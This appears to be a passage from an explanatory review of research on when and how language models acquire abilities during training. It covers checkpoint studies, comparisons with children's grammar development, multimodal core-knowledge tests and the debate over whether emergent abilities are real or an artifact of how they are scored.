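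Whether a model develops the ability to learn within a conversation can depend on its size as well as the amount of training. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines checkpoints of two OLMo-2 models on prompts containing labelled examples. Both models could copy a repeated label from the earliest checkpoint tested. By 630 billion tokens of training, the larger one, with 7 billion parameters, had also learned to use the kind of example to find the right label. The smaller one, with 1 billion parameters, still couldn't do this after 4 trillion tokens, so more training didn't make up for its smaller size.

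A smaller model trained for longer can perform about as well as a larger one. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, using the same basic design and mixture of text. Models with the same pretraining loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token, did about equally well on 12 benchmarks whatever their size. Some abilities may still appear only in larger models, because a small model may never reach the necessary loss however long it trains. The finding also may not extend to models from competing developers, which differ in data and design.

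### Grammar in children and in GPT-2

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of a small GPT-2 model from scratch to compare the order in which children and models learn grammar. The copies differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the training text. Every 100 training steps, the researchers ran 96 short tests of whether each copy gave a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one.

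By the end of training, all the copies did better than chance on 64 of the tests. For each copy, the researchers ranked these tests by how long it took to reach 90 percent of its final accuracy. The rankings of any two copies correlated at .74 on average, so the copies learned in a fairly consistent order. They began learning easy and hard skills at about the same time. In 95 percent of the tests, accuracy was already rising in the first 300 steps, though at different speeds.

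The data on children came from an earlier study of 54 Hebrew speakers aged 18 months to 6 years. The children first produced simple sentences, then questions with words like "what", then relative clauses, as in "The boy that I saw sang." In 46 of the 48 models, accuracy on English sentences of these three types passed 55 percent in the same order. If each model had learned them in random order, about 8 would have matched. However, all 48 models had the same design and were trained on the same text, so their results are closer to a single observation than to 48 independent ones.

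The tasks also differed, because the children had to produce the sentences while the models had to match a verb to its subject. A model can get the verb right in "The boys that the girls know sing" by matching it to the nearest noun, but this fails in "The boys that the girl knows sing". On relative clauses of this second kind, the models never did better than chance. They appeared to reach the last stage of learning grammar mostly by using a shortcut that worked on the easier sentences. The publicly released GPT-2 large, trained on about 200 times as much text, got more than 75 percent of the difficult sentences right.

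Evanson and colleagues leave open why children and models learned in the same order. Relative clauses are more complicated than simple sentences, but they are also rarer, so both children and models get less practice with them.

### Cognitive tests during training

In *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024) tested a wider range of abilities: numbers, grammar, concepts and fluid reasoning. They measured the last of these with a text version of Raven's matrices. They tested eight models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at all 154 published checkpoints for each model, or 1,232 checkpoints in total.

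Grammar improved mainly between 250 million and 7 billion training tokens, and fluid reasoning between 1 billion and 20 billion. Children show a similar order, acquiring much of their language before school and improving in fluid reasoning from elementary school through adolescence. The match is weak, as Shah and colleagues say. With only two abilities, the orders would match by chance half the time. The two training periods also overlap, since both abilities were improving between 1 billion and 7 billion tokens.

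All the Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order. This makes models of different sizes easier to compare, but the windows could partly reflect when certain documents appeared in the training data, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

The smallest finished model scored 72 percent on grammar and the largest scored 83 percent. On Raven's matrices, a reasoning test, their scores were 19 and 76 percent. Greater size therefore improved reasoning much more than grammar.

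In people, some social understanding comes before grammar. Eppe and Oudeyer (2021), in *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche*, cite research by Michael Tomasello showing that infants who understand very little language can guess what someone is trying to do and offer help. A language model can't develop social understanding before language, because it learns everything it knows about people's goals from text.

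### Repeating the same run

Researchers usually study a single training run, which is risky even when they want to know about only one kind of model. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added 45 runs to five existing ones to find out how much chance matters. They then had ten runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ten runs at each size differed in their random seed, a number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the training text.

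Training followed a very similar course across runs. In almost every run, the models began to do better than random guessing after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. Individual answers varied more, and for most of training the agreement between two runs was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.5. On questions with four options, this means two models give the same answer roughly 62 percent of the time if they use all the options equally often. Two models of the same size and accuracy can therefore get rather different questions right.

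Two of the ten largest models were outliers, with sudden jumps in their loss during training. A researcher who trained only one model of that size would have a one in five chance of unknowingly studying an outlier.

The moderate agreement may be partly due to model size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports that the predictions of larger models become more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never do.

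More recent work has looked at whether the order also holds across different families of models and different texts. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracks many simple tasks in four families with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The order in which models reached a fixed accuracy correlated at .81 across 45 pairs of models. Tasks that combine simpler ones mostly came after their components. (Putting a word into the plural and then translating it would be such a task.)

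Changing the training text or its order can change when a model's abilities develop. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) found that models learned verb meanings before grammar on every kind of text tested, and the gap was largest when they trained on speech addressed to children. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), small models trained on the same text in different orders, one of them based on the age at which children learn words. The models went through the same broad phases but spent different amounts of time in each. However, the phases came from one statistical model fitted to all the runs together, which makes shared phases easier to find.

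### Advanced skills without basic ones

If hard skills depended on simple ones in AI systems, a model that did well on the hard ones should rarely fail the simple ones. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested this on 230 models that accept pictures as well as text. They wrote 1,503 questions about 12 abilities and assigned each ability to one of Piaget's stages. In one task, a video shows someone hiding a ball under a cup and moving the cups around, and the model has to say where the ball is.

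| Ability | Assigned stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 | QVQ-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling where one object ends | Infancy | 85.7% | 87.2% | 78.8% | 82.6% |
| Knowing that hidden objects persist | Infancy | 88.1% | 52.9% | 57.0% | 53.2% |
| Seeing what another person sees | Childhood | 92.0% | 43.1% | 55.2% | 83.3% |
| Intuitive physics | Childhood | 91.5% | 58.8% | 75.5% | 59.1% |
| Understanding what others want | Adolescence | 82.0% | 85.2% | 87.5% | 30.7% |
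| Mechanical reasoning | Adolescence | 87.7% | 77.5% | 85.1% | 49.6% |
| Tool use | Adolescence | 91.9% | 96.9% | 98.2% | 94.8% |

GPT-4o and o1 mostly fit the description "advanced without basic". o1 did better than people at understanding what others want and at using tools, but scored more than 30 points below them on hidden objects. Across all the models, scores on three of the infant abilities correlated only weakly with scores on most of the later ones. Larger training budgets tend to raise all scores together, so these weak correlations are more informative than strong ones would have been. Scores on seven of the nine abilities from the earlier stages improved significantly less with model size than scores on the adolescent abilities did, and larger models were worse at judging what another person sees.

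Other results fit less well. QVQ-72B, a reasoning model, was good at working out what another person sees but very poor at understanding what others want. Several other models had a similar profile. The stages are also debatable. Li and colleagues treat understanding what others want as an adolescent ability, although infants show a simple form of it.

No infant could take this test, because it requires following a video, reading a question and choosing an answer. Psychologists find out whether babies know that hidden objects persist by watching where they look or reach. A model could fail the test because of poor vision, and adding a short explanation of the concept at the start of the prompt raised accuracy by more than 6 percent. The question about the ball is basic for a person who can see and remembers playing with cups, but it may not be basic for a model.

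Li and colleagues also altered 45 of the items so that the same question had the opposite answer. Some models that did well on the original items, including GPT-4o, scored below chance on the altered ones, which suggests that they relied on what such pictures usually show. Other models did the reverse, and almost none did equally well on both.

Li and colleagues compared models post-trained for reasoning with similar models trained only to follow instructions, and found no significant difference for 10 of the 12 abilities. The reasoning models were worse at seeing what another person sees.

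The newest models in this study, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are several generations old. *Profiles of Mind* (2026) compares ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek with people on tests of cognitive development. An earlier version reported perfect scores on language but a very large gap between spatial tasks and verbal and mathematical ones. Later models therefore still had a profile that would be strange in a person, though the gap is more clearly between kinds of material than between early and late abilities.

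The company should therefore test the easy cases too. Checking whether a model copies dates correctly takes very little effort.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Accuracy stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rises steeply. If abilities really appear like this, nobody can predict the next model's abilities by extrapolating from earlier ones.

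In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of which must be right, and mistakes are independent. If the accuracy per token is p, the chance of a correct answer is p<sup>10</sup>.

| Accuracy per token | Answers completely right |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

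Doubling the accuracy per token from 0.3 to 0.6 barely changes the score, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 55 points. A model that improves steadily can therefore seem to acquire the ability suddenly.

A similar effect can occur when the answer is a single letter. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a benchmark often turns a continuous quantity into a yes or no by applying a threshold. For example, a model might give the right option on every four-option question a probability of 20 percent, divide the rest equally among the other three, and always pick the most probable option. It would get every question wrong. If that probability slowly rose to 30 percent, accuracy would jump from 0 to 100 percent as it passed 25 percent. In a real test, the questions would cross the threshold at different times, so accuracy would rise less steeply.

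This explains the shape of many curves, but it doesn't make the stricter score wrong. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises one of the smoother measures, which counts how many tokens someone would have to change to correct an answer. By that measure, 9,237 is almost right when the correct sum is 4,237. A researcher who wants to forecast progress may prefer the smoother measure, but the company needs the stricter score because it can't pay an invoice unless every digit is correct.

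### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

The original paper on emergence had already tested scoring rules that give partial credit, and the jump in performance remained on three tasks. Du and colleagues later found that performance improved steadily from the start on eight of their 12 benchmarks. On the other four, including GSM8K and MMLU, it stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2.

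Du and colleagues checked MMLU and a similar Chinese exam with two continuous measures. The probability the model gave to the right option also began to rise at a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer, improved more at that point but had already been improving. The researchers don't count this earlier improvement as learning the task, because a model can improve its score just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers.

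What the models learned at a loss of 2.2 is less clear. An MMLU score depends on both knowledge and the ability to answer with an option's letter. The format alone can't explain why MMLU scores rose later, because scores on a reading test with a similar format rose from the beginning. Du and colleagues think MMLU and GSM8K were simply harder.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, propose that chance produces many of the jumps in ability. They used hundreds of random seeds to train small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not.

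Suppose that models trained with different random seeds score either 90 percent or 0 on a task, and that the share scoring 90 is 20 percent at one model size, 50 percent at the next and 80 percent at the one after. The average score rises gradually, from 18 to 45 to 72 percent. But a researcher who trains one model of each size will see only scores of 0 or 90, and may conclude that the ability appears at a particular size, when a different seed could have made it appear at another.

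Zhao and colleagues found the same two groups when they used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule didn't create them. They also made 80 copies of a Qwen model with 500 million parameters, replaced the last layer of each with different random numbers, and trained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some copies scored near 0 because they didn't give a valid option, while others scored 25 percent or more. All the copies of a Qwen model three times as large learned the format. The sudden change in this experiment was in the ability to answer in the test's format rather than in knowledge of subjects such as history or law.

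Some abrupt changes can be seen inside the network, without a benchmark. Early in training, language models form *induction heads*, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it then. A 2022 study found that these heads form rather suddenly, after about 2.5 billion tokens, and that models start making better use of examples in the prompt at the same time. In the PolyPythias runs, answers stopped being random at about this point.

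*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) follows activity through the layers of one Pythia model at 19 checkpoints. The inertia coefficient dropped abruptly to near zero, while the contraction rate changed without such a jump. So whether development looks sudden depends partly on what researchers measure, even within one network.

A model's behaviour and its internal mechanisms don't have to change together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the way abilities are scored explains why some of them seem to appear suddenly, but not all. The review considers it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in mechanism.

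### Why a theory is hard to build

A theory of development would have to predict which abilities appear, in what order and under which conditions. Most of the data for such a theory exist only within the companies that train the models.

Few developers publish checkpoints, and those who do often save them too rarely, or train models that are too weak, to show how abilities develop. Shah and colleagues couldn't use the 360 checkpoints of a model called Amber, because they were 4 billion tokens apart and grammar begins to develop after 250 million. In the study of labelled examples, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters was at chance at every checkpoint, so its results don't show the order of learning. The PolyPythias models are smaller and did no better than chance on several of their harder tests. The abilities people argue about, such as abstract reasoning, appear mainly in models whose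 training nobody outside the developer can follow.

Training a large model repeatedly costs too much, so researchers have to estimate the role of chance from small models. To avoid that cost, Zhao and colleagues replaced one layer of a trained model, which only roughly approximates retraining it.

Training conditions also change from one model to the next. Developers alter the mixture of text, sometimes during a run, and add new kinds of post-training. If a new model learns arithmetic earlier than the old one, the cause could be its size, its data or its design. By the time researchers have examined a model closely, its developer has usually replaced it. By contrast, children born today develop much like those born in 1960, so psychologists can spend decades on a theory of childhood.

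A theory of how AI systems develop abilities may also need to cover learners that choose their own experience. Eppe and Oudeyer describe simulated learners that prefer whatever they are currently getting better at. One, which had an artificial vocal tract, went through babbling phases much like those of infants, although nobody had programmed them. A language model doesn't choose what it learns from in pretraining, but a system that decides what to practise might develop abilities in an order that its training text doesn't determine.

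### What the order of acquisition can show

Cronbach and Meehl held that a law such as "skill A comes before skill B" could help define a construct. Under a theory in which reasoning depends on keeping track of several facts, a model shouldn't become good at reasoning before it can keep track of them. If it appears to, either the theory is wrong for models or one of the tests measures something else.

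The expected order is much weaker evidence, because it can come about in other ways. The simpler skill may just be more common in the training text. Or the order may follow from arithmetic. If a task has two steps and a model gets each of them right 80 percent of the time, it will complete both only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time. With a pass mark of 70 percent, the model passes each step before it passes the whole task, even if learning the steps did nothing to help it learn the combination. This may account for part of the regular order in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*

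Exceptions are therefore more useful. When a model passes a combined task before it can do one of its components, it probably has another way of getting the answer, and the researcher knows where to look for a shortcut.

Children and models can have similar learning curves without learning in the same way. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) recommends changing the training and checking whether development changes as the theory predicts. For example, researchers could remove most simple sentences from the training text but keep the relative clauses, or do the reverse. If models trained with few simple sentences also failed to learn relative clauses, but models missing an equal amount of other text still learned them, that would be good evidence that learning simple sentences helps models learn relative clauses. This experiment would be impossible with children, but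 with small models it only takes computing time.

Checkpoints can also show when a test starts to measure something different. In Evanson's models, the score on relative clauses rose because the models got the easy sentences right, while the larger GPT-2 also got the difficult ones right. Researchers who score the two kinds separately can see when a high score starts to require some grammar. They can then look for the mechanism by disabling components at each checkpoint, as *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* did. Disabling 16 components removed the smaller model's preference for a repeated label even at the earliest checkpoint, so the model already depended on them at that point.
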